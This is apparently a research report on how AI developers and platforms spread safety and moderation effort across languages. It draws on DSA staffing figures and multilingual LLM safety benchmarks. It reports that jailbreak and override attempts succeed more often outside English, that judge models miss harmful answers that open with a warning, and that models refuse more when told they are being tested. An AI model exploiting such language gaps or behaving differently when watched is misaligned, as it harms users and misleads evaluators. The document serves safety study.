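The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has produced more systematic figures. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how many people moderate content in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of 2025. Meta counts Facebook and Instagram reviewers together, so dividing that count by Facebook users alone overstates the number of reviewers per user in every language. The ratios are still useful for comparing languages, especially those whose main countries have similar numbers of users.

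| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users in main country | Reviewers per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 60 | 4.5 million | 13.3 |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 million | 5.2 |
| Slovak | 69 | 3.3 million | 20.9 |
| Finnish | 22 | 3.2 million | 6.9 |
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 24.3 |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 5.0 |
| German | 635 | 37.1 million (Germany and Austria) | 17.1 |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 5.5 |

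Meta's reviewer staffing is consistent with speakers' incomes in only one of three language pairs. Danish has fewer than half as many reviewers as Bulgarian, and Finnish has about a third as many as Slovak, although Danish and Finnish speakers have higher incomes. German fits the market view better, with about three times as many reviewers per user as Polish.

Meta does not explain the differences. Bulgarian reviewers probably cost less to hire than Danish ones, and Danes may post more in English. Croatian reviewers can read Serbian and Bosnian, so they may also cover countries outside the EU. These explanations concern a reviewer's cost or usefulness more than the users' value to Meta.

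Very small languages get almost no reviewers. Meta reported three each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. Spanish and Portuguese accounted for about two thirds of the total, but those teams also serve Latin America, so their numbers can't be compared with those for other languages. Meta also had about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for content such as nudity, which they can judge without knowing the language.

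Languages with more reviewers did not clearly have more accurate automated moderation. Meta later restored 18.5% of the German Facebook posts that its automated systems had acted on, but only 6.4% of the Estonian ones. Meta cautions that not every restored post had been removed by mistake, and that it doesn't restore every post that was. It had only three Estonian reviewers, so the low Estonian rate could mean that the systems made few errors or that nobody corrected them.

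Staffing also varies widely between companies. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, compared eight platforms in the second half of 2025. Snapchat had 21 Danish-speaking moderators per million Danish users, TikTok had 7, Facebook and Instagram had 6 combined, and YouTube had 3. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had none. All eight had the same language, rich population and supply of Danish speakers to work with, so these factors can't explain the differences.

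The Danish centre concludes that platforms favour the large languages of western and southern Europe over Nordic and eastern European ones. Meta's figures for Polish, Danish and Latvian fit that description, but those for Bulgarian, Slovak and Croatian do not.

The results are also mixed when moderator numbers are compared with the amount of content in each language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and other universities, used staffing reports from 2023 and 2024. According to its abstract, relative to the amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. According to a summary of the study, YouTube gave most EU languages proportionally more moderators than English. On X, Italian and Bulgarian had similar numbers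 of moderators, although there was 78 times as much content in Italian.

The study also found many people with no moderator for their national language. The Media Leader puts their number in the EU at 16 million on X, 8 million on LinkedIn and 7 million on Snapchat. X had few moderators even in some large languages. According to the Daily Dot, an early X report listed 2,294 moderators for the EU, of whom 81 worked mainly in German and 2 in Italian. Italy is a large, rich country with plenty of Italian speakers to hire, so neither the market nor a shortage of expertise explains why X had so few Italian moderators.

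All these ratios depend on companies' own counts, which are often unreliable. Meta first reported 6 Danish moderators for the second half of 2023 and later corrected this to 25. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first reports in the EU's new standard format and found problems on all eight platforms it examined. YouTube, for instance, claimed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Small differences between languages or platforms therefore mean little, but an error of that kind could not produce a gap as large as the one between Italian and English on X.

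### Cuts to moderation staff

Platforms are now cutting their moderation teams. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, and even then it had none for Maltese or Irish (Kroet, 2024). Social Media Today reported that TikTok had 3,738 two years later, although its EU audience was still growing, and that Meta's EU moderators fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between the company's two reports in 2026.

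TikTok cut its Danish-speaking moderators by 59%, from 27 in 2023 to 11 by late 2025, while it cut its whole EU team by 41% between 2024 and 2026. The Danish centre estimates that people under 18 account for 43% of the time Danes spend exposed to TikTok content. A company that allocated staff by risk would need a good reason to cut so deeply where children account for so much of the viewing time.

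Automation could be such a reason. TikTok now makes 94.1% of its removals without human review, and Meta plans to replace many moderators with AI systems. Fewer moderators may therefore mean that safety effort has moved to software. Whether Danish users lose protection depends on how well the software works in Danish, which staff counts don't measure.

### What AI developers must report and what they choose to

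On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being.

The wording of the Digital Services Act suggests that OpenAI may not have to publish its moderation staff numbers by language. Article 42, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, places that duty on very large online platforms and does not mention search engines. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* states that search engines must also report on their moderation teams' linguistic expertise, but that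 page is a summary with no legal force, so the Act's wording is the better guide. OpenAI's first report is due within six months of designation, by the end of February 2027.

Even a full count might miss most of the relevant staff. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that it is unclear how far the designation covers the chat function. Lawmakers also wrote the staffing duty for services where people review users' posts, so people who write refusal examples in Polish, or check how a model answers a suicidal teenager, may not count as moderators. The duty covers only official EU languages, so the count would provide no information about Hausa, Bengali or Amharic.

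The staffing figures that AI developers have published voluntarily mostly cover single projects, such as the number of languages GPT-4o's red-teamers spoke or the number of experts OpenAI recruited for IndQA. These figures are a poor substitute for a count of permanent staff and regular contractors by language, because a company can recruit hundreds of speakers for a few weeks and keep none of them to fix the problems they find.

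Meta both runs platforms and develops models, so the languages covered by its content reviewers and its models can be roughly compared. In the first half of 2025, it had reviewers in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages. Its Llama 3.1 model, released the year before, supported only six of them. Reviewing posts takes less specialized skill than red-teaming a model, but Meta already employed or contracted people who understood harmful content in Danish and Polish. A shortage of qualified people therefore can't fully explain why Llama's safety testing left out those languages.

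### How far the social media evidence carries over

Moderators have to keep reading new posts, so a platform with twice as much Polish content needs roughly twice as many Polish reviewers. The cost of making a model safe in Polish depends much less on how many Polish speakers use it. Staff per user is therefore a reasonable measure for Facebook but a poor one for Claude or ChatGPT. For a model, it matters more whether a language has a competent team at all, and a small team could protect many people.

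Neglecting a language may also do less damage in a language model than on a social media platform. In 2020 Facebook could not screen for hate speech in Amharic until someone built a classifier for it. A language model may get some protection in Amharic from safety training in other languages, even if its developer has no Amharic-speaking staff. Facebook's missing classifiers are therefore weak evidence that today's chatbots are equally unprotected in the same languages.

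The evidence about how companies make decisions applies better to AI developers. Facebook had people whose job was to identify the most dangerous places, yet most of the time it spent on misinformation went to the United States. AI developers also have their headquarters, their critics and many of their most valuable customers in a few countries. They may face even less pressure to correct the imbalance, because chatbot conversations are private. Two Facebook researchers found large amounts of hate speech and calls for violence in India just by opening a test account in Kerala, but when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone there, usually only that person sees it.

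## Whether safety training in English protects users of other languages

Unequal safety effort would matter much less if training in one language protected people who use another. In tests, some recent models respond about equally safely to simple harmful requests in a few major languages. In African languages, the results depend heavily on the model. There is very little evidence about long conversations with people in distress in languages other than English.

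### Simple requests in major languages

Anthropic's February tests are the best evidence that a model can protect users of different languages about equally. Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmless response rates in the seven tested languages differed by at most 0.7 percentage points, with Russian lowest and Hindi highest. Anthropic's margins of error imply roughly 9,000 responses per language, if it divided them equally, so each rate should be accurate to about 0.2 percentage points. Requests in Russian got harmful help about four times as often as requests in Hindi, but still less than 1% of the time.

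Some of Hindi's lead may be general caution. The same model refused 0.94% of harmless requests in Hindi, compared with 0.21% in English.

Anthropic may have done safety training in all seven languages, so experiments that train a model on English preferences are more direct evidence of transfer. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which such training made models better at rejecting unsafe requests in other languages too. But a Stanford paper, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), cites work by Shen and colleagues (2024) in which safety training often helped more in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones.

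Anthropic's results are also limited because they cover no low-resource language, include harder requests only in English and rely on the company's own grading. A model can pass more than 99% of an easy test in every language and still perform very differently across languages on harder requests.

### A joint government test in ten languages

Public bodies from nine jurisdictions, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, found larger gaps in the tests described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). By February 2025 the group had tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. It published their results under the labels Model A and Model B, without saying which was which.

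The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 tried to make the model ignore its instructions or reveal a secret, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The partners translated the prompts into nine languages, though only part of the set into Cantonese and Farsi. Human reviewers decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

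On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of English, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language. Both models did best on intellectual property and worst on attempts to override their instructions, especially outside English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below it for Model B.

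| Language | Comparison with English or between models |
|---|---|
| French | About 1 point apart overall; 6 to 8 points better on private information, 8 to 10 points worse on override attempts |
| Japanese | Override attempts succeeded 63.7% of the time against 26.3% in English for one model, and 33% against 23% for the other |
| Korean | Of 127 override attempts where the models' answers led to different outcomes, 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English |
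| Mandarin | Weaker than English; the two models handled 65% and 67% of override attempts acceptably |
| Cantonese | No significant difference on privacy and intellectual property |
| Farsi | Of 496 answers, 21 were unacceptable where the English one was acceptable |
| Malay | Generally weaker, often because a warning came before harmful help |
| Swahili | Up to 31 points between the two models on the same type of harm |
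| Telugu | Inconsistent; one model gave over 75% of its answers in English |

Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text, so a shortage of data can't explain the weak results on override attempts in those languages. The difficulty of the request seems to matter more. On 49 ordinary questions about private or sensitive information, one model gave acceptable answers slightly more often in Japanese (91.7%) than in English (89.6%). A developer that tested only such questions would have missed the weakness on override attempts in Japanese.

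The Telugu results probably make the models look safer than they were. The reviewer marked many answers harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. Most languages had few reviewers, and the published results come from a single run per language, so Vij and colleagues treat them as indicative. Both models are also now old.

### How reliable model judges are

The exercise also compared a model judge with the human reviewers. They disagreed most in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). They disagreed in 5% of cases or fewer in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili.

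These figures seem to include disagreements about whether an answer counted as a refusal, which matter less than disagreements about harm. In French, the judge and the reviewers agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

The detailed Japanese results are more worrying. Both models answered one set of 400 prompts, and reviewers found 111 of the 800 answers unacceptable. The judge caught only 52 of them, so using the judge alone would have given a failure rate of 6.5% instead of the reviewers' 13.9%. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so the true gap could be larger.

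Across languages, the model judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reported in an early summary that the automated grades looked fairly similar across languages until people checked them, and that errors were most common in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. Similar scores from a model judge are therefore weak evidence that users of different languages are equally protected.

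Newer judges do better, at least in some languages. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to grade answers in ten languages. On a sample of 300, it agreed with one human evaluator 93.2% of the time and with another 96.6% of the time. But native speakers checked only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and the evaluators read most of the others through Google Translate. A person who relies on a translation may miss the same things as the judge.

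For *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test in seven African languages, three native speakers labeled each of 1,500 answers in six of those languages. GPT-4.1, which also judged the answers, agreed with the speakers less often in languages with less data and in scripts that models support less well.

In a safety report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in 18 languages. Their "multilingual safety" results measure how well each model judged whether content was harmful, not how safely it answered. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model catches most of the unsafe content and raises few false alarms.

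On prompts covering general kinds of harm, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 in every language tested. On prompts based on particular countries' AI rules, its scores ranged from 0.74 in Japanese to 0.91 in Arabic, with 0.80 in Hindi and 0.89 in English. When it judged answers against those rules, it scored 0.76 in English but only 0.55 in Hindi and Arabic. The other models did much worse on the country-specific material. A judge that works well across languages on widely recognized harms may therefore be unreliable where the definition of harm depends on the country.

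### Separating mistranslation from weaker safeguards

A model may give a harmful answer in Swahili because its safeguards are weaker there, because Swahili is difficult for all models, or because a bad translation changed the request. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of each question. Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is

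P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe that model is in this language than in English |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the language is for all models |
| τ | How much harder this particular request is in this language, beyond everything else |
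| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose α is 1, β and δ are 0, and θ is 3. The model then answers the English request safely 95% of the time. If γ is 0.5 in Swahili, that rate falls to 92%, and if the request also has a τ of 1, it falls to 82%. The overall failure rate alone would not show that most of the loss came from that one request.

To stop the formula from shifting difficulty freely between γ and τ, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed τ was small for most other requests unless the data clearly showed otherwise. They then compared τ with ratings of translation quality.

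The data came from 315 requests in ten languages, each sent ten times to 61 model configurations. These were only 16 models from five developers, run with different settings for randomness. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model failed most often in English. Those 22 included all 16 Grok configurations and all four from DeepSeek, so this is a pattern in particular model families more than a general rule. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

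Across its configurations, Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstood requests don't explain the gap, because they accounted for only 2.2% of the answers that Zhang and colleagues checked. On a second set of requests, 22 configurations again failed most in English, although more of them were GPT models and fewer were Grok. Zhang and colleagues can't explain why some configurations fail most in English. Still, the pattern means that equal or better results in other languages are not always reassuring, because a model with weak safeguards in English has little protection to carry over to them.

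Mistranslation was a minor cause. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found problems in 11% of them. One translation turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up. Bad translations produced some of the most extreme values of τ, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation overall.

Culture may explain some of the rest. The native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated requests that still had extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these 12 referred to American institutions or slurs, while others sounded less threatening in the second language. The largest values of τ were more common for physical crimes such as theft than for abstract harms such as discrimination.

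Models were less consistent in low-resource languages, giving a safe answer to a request on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. A test that runs each request once can miss failures that users will eventually encounter. However, a model judge rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, so some of the recorded failures may not have been dangerous.

### Results in African languages

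*TukaBench* has 986 prompts in each of Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba, some set in African contexts. Akinode and colleagues sorted answers into harmful help, refusals and off-target answers, in which the model neither helped nor refused and often seemed not to have understood. The last two columns below show harmful help as a share of harmful help and refusals combined.

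| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Off-target, African languages | Harmful share of the rest, English | Harmful share of the rest, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 41% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 17% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 6% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 44.0% | 3% | 4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 10.3% | 19% | 13% |
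| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | about 24% | 15% | 43% |

GPT-3.5 seems equally safe in English and the African languages when off-target answers are included. Without them, it shows a much weaker tendency to refuse in the African languages, which its failure to understand had hidden. But off-target answers don't always mean confusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave them to 21.9% of the English prompts, so it may sometimes avoid a harmful request without openly refusing.

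Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most useful case, because Anthropic tested it too. In the seven languages Anthropic tested, its harmless response rate varied only between 98.33% and 98.98%. In *TukaBench*, it gave harmful help more than twice as often in the African languages as in English. Its English failure rate there was also about ten times what Anthropic had reported, so Akinode and colleagues used harder requests, a stricter standard or both. Good results in Arabic and Korean don't guarantee similar protection in Hausa.

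OpenAI's newer models refused far more of the prompts in the African languages, with the share rising from 17.8% for GPT-3.5 to 60.7% for GPT-4o and 83.1% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's remaining gap with English may be larger than it appears, because Akinode and colleagues had dropped some English prompts that it refused easily, which probably raised its failure rate in English. Their tests predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the results don't show how well those models protect speakers of the seven languages.

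Other tests found larger losses. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, reports that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, and three open models never refused a Yoruba prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the requests and gave little harmful help in English, Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin. A developer can therefore make a model both capable and reasonably safe in a language with little data.

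Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harm. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that when models write poorly in a language, open-ended tests can count bad grammar as a safety failure. For this reason, the counts of harmful help in *TukaBench* are better evidence than falling refusal rates.

Grok's results also show that good results on simple requests are a poor guide to how well safeguards resist an attacker, even in a language with abundant data. Grok gave less help with harmful requests in the African languages than in English, as it had in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But Ma and colleagues found that under one kind of deliberate attack, Grok 4.1 Fast stayed safe 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese.

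### Why protection fails to carry over

Some models understand a request but don't connect it with refusing. Oppong and colleagues looked for this inside small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They averaged each model's internal activity on unsafe English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. The difference, r(en), is the direction in which a model's activity moves when it meets an unsafe request. They calculated the same difference in each African language, r(ℓ), and measured how much of the English signal it retained:

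retained share = 100 × [r(en) · r(ℓ)] / [r(en) · r(en)]

A score of 100% would mean that the full English signal appeared in the other language, and a negative score means that the activity moved in the opposite direction. Most scores were below 10%. Hausa scored 1.0% in Qwen 2.5 and −1.6% in Llama. Swahili scored 27.3% in Llama but −7.4% in Mistral, so the same language can score very differently in two models of similar size.

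Rewriting the prompts to suit local culture had no consistent effect on these scores, so unfamiliar references alone don't seem to explain the weakness in these small models. But Oppong and colleagues measured the models' internal activity, not their answers, and a model might refuse through some other mechanism. Large commercial models may also behave differently, as GPT-5.2's high refusal rate suggests.

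Filters outside the model could catch what it misses, but the ones researchers have tested work poorly in African languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests filters on about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, half safe and half unsafe, each labeled by three native speakers. Nearly half of the specialized filters had F1 scores of 0.53 or lower, where random guessing would score about 0.5. General-purpose language models recognized unsafe prompts better than the filters did.

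These were mostly open filters that anyone can download, not the private ones around Claude or ChatGPT. Akinode and colleagues also tested commercial models through the interfaces that businesses use, without the standing instructions that the companies add on their own chatbot sites. In Anthropic's pooled results, those instructions greatly reduced Fable 5.1's failures. People using the sites may therefore be safer than university tests suggest, at least in languages where the instructions work well.

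A lack of safety training in the language itself is probably an important cause, because adding it helps. Azime and colleagues substantially improved models' safety by training them on examples from their set, and their small filters performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. Including a language in general training isn't enough. Aya 101 was trained on Yoruba but still understood it poorly, and was one of the three models that never refused a Yoruba prompt.

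### People in distress

Some evidence about single messages is reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.73% of messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, in combined results from the seven languages Anthropic tested. If each language had the same number of messages, the failure rate in any one language would be at most about 1.9%.

Long conversations are harder to judge. Sonnet 4.6 scored 98% on Anthropic's automated test of conversations about self-harm. Anthropic's experts read the transcripts and found that the model sometimes referred people to crisis services late or not at all, and sometimes offered itself as an alternative to a helpline. The automated criteria did not cover these faults. In a language where no expert reviews the transcripts, Anthropic would have only the automated score.

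*SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety checks, or 24.9% when they had instructions for dealing with teenagers. Even with the instructions, they failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. The paper leaves multilingual conversations to future work.

Safety training in English seems least likely to protect users of other languages when they show distress indirectly, because people hint at despair through idioms and references that differ between languages. *EMPATH* (2026), a test for emotional-support chatbots in Mexican Spanish, makes this point about idioms and notes that the right crisis services differ too.

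Differences in tone can also matter. When a prompt in the joint government exercise raised the idea of denying girls an education, the English answer strongly condemned it, while the Farsi answer said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only mildly. Both answers were acceptable under the exercise's rules, so the difference did not affect the scores.

### Languages with and without evidence of protection

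The evidence supports a judgement only for simple harmful requests. For deliberate attacks and long conversations with people in distress, none of these tests shows that protection in any other language reliably matches protection in English.

| Languages | Protection on simple requests | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | Shown for recent Claude models | Rates within about half a point of English |
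| Bengali, Italian, Thai, Vietnamese | Doubtful | Some model families do worse than in English and others better |
| Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba | Doubtful | Small gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro, large gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Farsi, Malay, Telugu | Doubtful | Detailed results only for two old open models |
| Burmese, Danish | Untested | No results in any of these tests |

Danish and Bengali, the pair best suited to separating market size from risk, are therefore hard to compare. Danish is closely related to languages with a lot of data, so English safety training may well carry over to it, but none of these researchers tested this. Bengali has been tested more, but the results vary too much between models for a developer to assume that its own model is safe in Bengali.

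## Whether safety effort can be allocated by risk

A developer allocating safety effort by risk would need two rules, because harm to users grows with the number of users in a language, while severe misuse depends mainly on where safeguards are weakest.

### One rule for each kind of harm

To reduce user harm, a developer should spend its next unit of money in the language where it prevents the most harm:

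harm prevented = E × Δf × S

E is the number of dangerous requests users make in the language each year, Δf is how far one more unit of spending lowers the failure rate, and S is the average severity of a failure. The developer has to recalculate as work proceeds, because the first repairs in a language usually achieve more than later ones. A language with many users and poor protection can still rank low if more spending there would barely lower the failure rate.

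For severe misuse, a simple model of the overall risk is

risk = the highest value of f(ℓ) × u(ℓ) in any language ℓ

Here f(ℓ) is the failure rate in a language and u(ℓ) is how useful the model's help would be to an attacker who asked in it. The number of speakers is not in the formula. Halving the failure rate in English achieves nothing if an attacker can get the same help in Burmese. The formula overstates the danger somewhat, because some attackers will never find the weakest language and monitoring may catch others while they look. But a developer also has to search for the weakest language, so it needs at least basic tests in many languages, whereas the rule for user harm favours thorough work in a few.

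### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has $4 million to divide among four languages in units of $500,000. One user in a hundred makes a dangerous request each year, all failures are equally severe, and each unit spent on a language halves its failure rate. "Rich" and "poor" describe a language's speakers.

| Language | Users | Yearly revenue | Failure rate | Harmful answers a year |
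|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, rich | 20 million | $800 million | 1% | 2,000 |
| Small, rich | 2 million | $80 million | 2% | 400 |
| Large, poor | 15 million | $15 million | 6% | 9,000 |
| Small, poor | 1 million | $1 million | 10% | 1,000 |

The developer could divide the units in proportion to revenue, or use each one where it prevents the most harmful answers. It could also raise the minimum level of protection by always working on the language with the highest failure rate. A fourth plan first brings every language to a failure rate of 3% or less, then uses the remaining units where they prevent the most harmful answers.

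| Division | Large, rich | Small, rich | Large, poor | Small, poor | Harmful answers left | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By revenue | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10,216 | 10% |
| By user harm | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1,681 | 5% |
| Minimum floor | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3,388 | 1% |
| 3% limit, then user harm | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1,713 | 2.5% |

With no spending there would be 12,400 harmful answers, and allocating spending by revenue prevents less than a fifth of them. Allocating it by user harm prevents the most, but leaves a 5% failure rate in the small, poor language. An attacker with 20 independent attempts there would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 18% under the minimum floor. The combined plan leaves only 31 more harmful answers than allocating by user harm alone, and it halves the highest failure rate. A modest floor adds so few harmful answers here because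 the language that needs it most also has some user harm to prevent.

The developer would not know these failure rates exactly. Suppose the rate for the large, rich language is reliable, but each of the other three could be up to three times higher or lower. The large, poor language would still have the most user harm, or tie for it, with between 3,000 and 27,000 harmful answers. The small, poor language could rank anywhere from tied for first to last. Any of the three languages with uncertain rates could have the weakest safeguards, so the ranking for severe misuse is less reliable than the top of the ranking for user harm.

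A plan based on wrong estimates can still do well. If the true rates were 2% in the large, poor language and 30% in the small, poor one, the combined plan would leave 1,838 harmful answers and the plan based on user harm alone would leave 2,494. The plan that divides effort by revenue is the worst of the four throughout these ranges.

This result assumes that spending is equally effective in every language, and it could change if that is wrong. If a unit of spending cut failures in the large, poor language by only a tenth, the first unit would prevent 900 harmful answers there, compared with 1,000 in the large, rich language. A developer guided by risk would then start with the rich language. Shortages of data and expertise therefore belong in the calculation, but only to the extent that they make spending less effective, which the developer would have to measure.

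### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends using risk to choose which languages to cover in weapons and cyber tests. Its criteria are the number of speakers, the diversity of language families and scripts, low-resource status, threat activity in the region, and how likely attackers are to exploit weaker safeguards. Because nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, it suggests three tiers.

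| Tier | Languages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First | High-priority languages, chosen by speakers, presence of dangerous groups, family and script diversity, and available resources | Full |
| Second | Additional languages | Basic |
| Third | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety floor and targeted research |

For jailbreaks and other adversarial tests, the Forum wants a broader threshold for including a language.

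This is close to the combined plan in the example, and revenue is not among the criteria. It makes sense to sample languages with different scripts and from different families. If safeguards hold in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, a developer has more reason to expect them to hold in untested languages than if it had tested only French, Spanish and Italian. The number of speakers is harder to justify as a criterion for severe misuse, although it may roughly indicate how many potential attackers know a language well enough to exploit it without translation software.

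The proposal is too vague to constrain a developer much. The Forum does not suggest how many languages belong in each tier, how to weigh the criteria against each other, or what failure rate the floor should allow. Available resources count in favour of placing a language in the first tier, so a developer could fill that tier with English, Mandarin and a few European languages. Tiers also achieve little without tools. Facebook ranked Ethiopia among its highest-risk countries but had no misinformation classifier for it. The brief covers only weapons and cyber risks, so it gives no guidance on dividing work on suicide or incitement across languages.

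### Who knows about usage and harm in each language

Developers already have good data on usage. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) assigns each user a primary language, the one they write the most messages in. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Among languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown fastest as a share of all users since 2023. At least a million people therefore use ChatGPT mainly in Burmese, so OpenAI should not treat the risk to them as hypothetical.

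These counts leave out anyone under 18, an important group when considering harm to users, and they count a person who switches between Hindi and English under only one language. Outsiders know much less. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis on the OECD's AI site, relies on web traffic by country, and its breakdown by age omits 11 countries, including Senegal and Malta, for lack of data.

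The number of users is only part of E, because people may make dangerous requests more often in some languages than in others. A developer can estimate these rates without staff reading private messages. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system in which a model groups millions of conversations by topic and shows staff only the overall patterns. It found, for example, that conversations in Japanese dealt with elder care unusually often. Anthropic could use the same method to count conversations about self-harm in Hindi or Arabic, provided the model recognised them equally well in both languages.

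Records of actual harm are much scarcer. Someone who follows bad advice in a crisis may never tell the developer, and a family attacked by a mob may not know that a chatbot helped write the incitement. Reports would also be biased, since people complain more where they have lawyers, journalists and a complaint form in their own language. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on failure rates in tests.

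Developers cannot guess those rates from the amount of data in a language. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) compared chatbots' responses in different languages to requests involving coercive control of women. Among the five systems whose behaviour varied, refusals were least common in Chinese, which has abundant data, and among the most common in Catalan, which has far less. Claude and GPT-5.5 refused consistently in every language.

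Tests may also make models look safer than they are in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) told four open-weight models that they were taking part in a safety test. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 percentage points in five Indian languages and by 10.6 points in English. A developer comparing risk across languages should make its tests resemble ordinary conversations, or it may underestimate the danger more in some languages than in others.

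### How large a test has to be

Small tests produce misleading rankings of languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. The best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance when each had 100 test cases, and by 4.6 points when each had 400. A developer that moved money to the worst-ranked language would often be responding to random variation.

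They calculate that about 200 cases per language are enough to detect one that does 10 points worse than the rest, and about 800 for one that does 5 points worse. Leading models fail less often than that on simple requests, so the differences that matter are smaller. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, a developer needs roughly this many cases in each language:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

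Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 cases. Separate results for five kinds of harm would take five times as many. Checking whether a language meets a minimum standard takes far fewer, because a language in which the safeguards mostly fail will stand out within 100 prompts.

### What a native-language test costs

Researchers have built such tests cheaply. Akinode and colleagues hired two native speakers for each of their seven African languages through Upwork, a freelancing site, and paid $0.50 a prompt. One pass through their 986 prompts cost about $500 per language. For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), researchers paid 50 students $18 an hour to label and translate material in seven Southeast Asian languages. Six of the students spoke Burmese, so qualified people were available even while Myanmar was at war.

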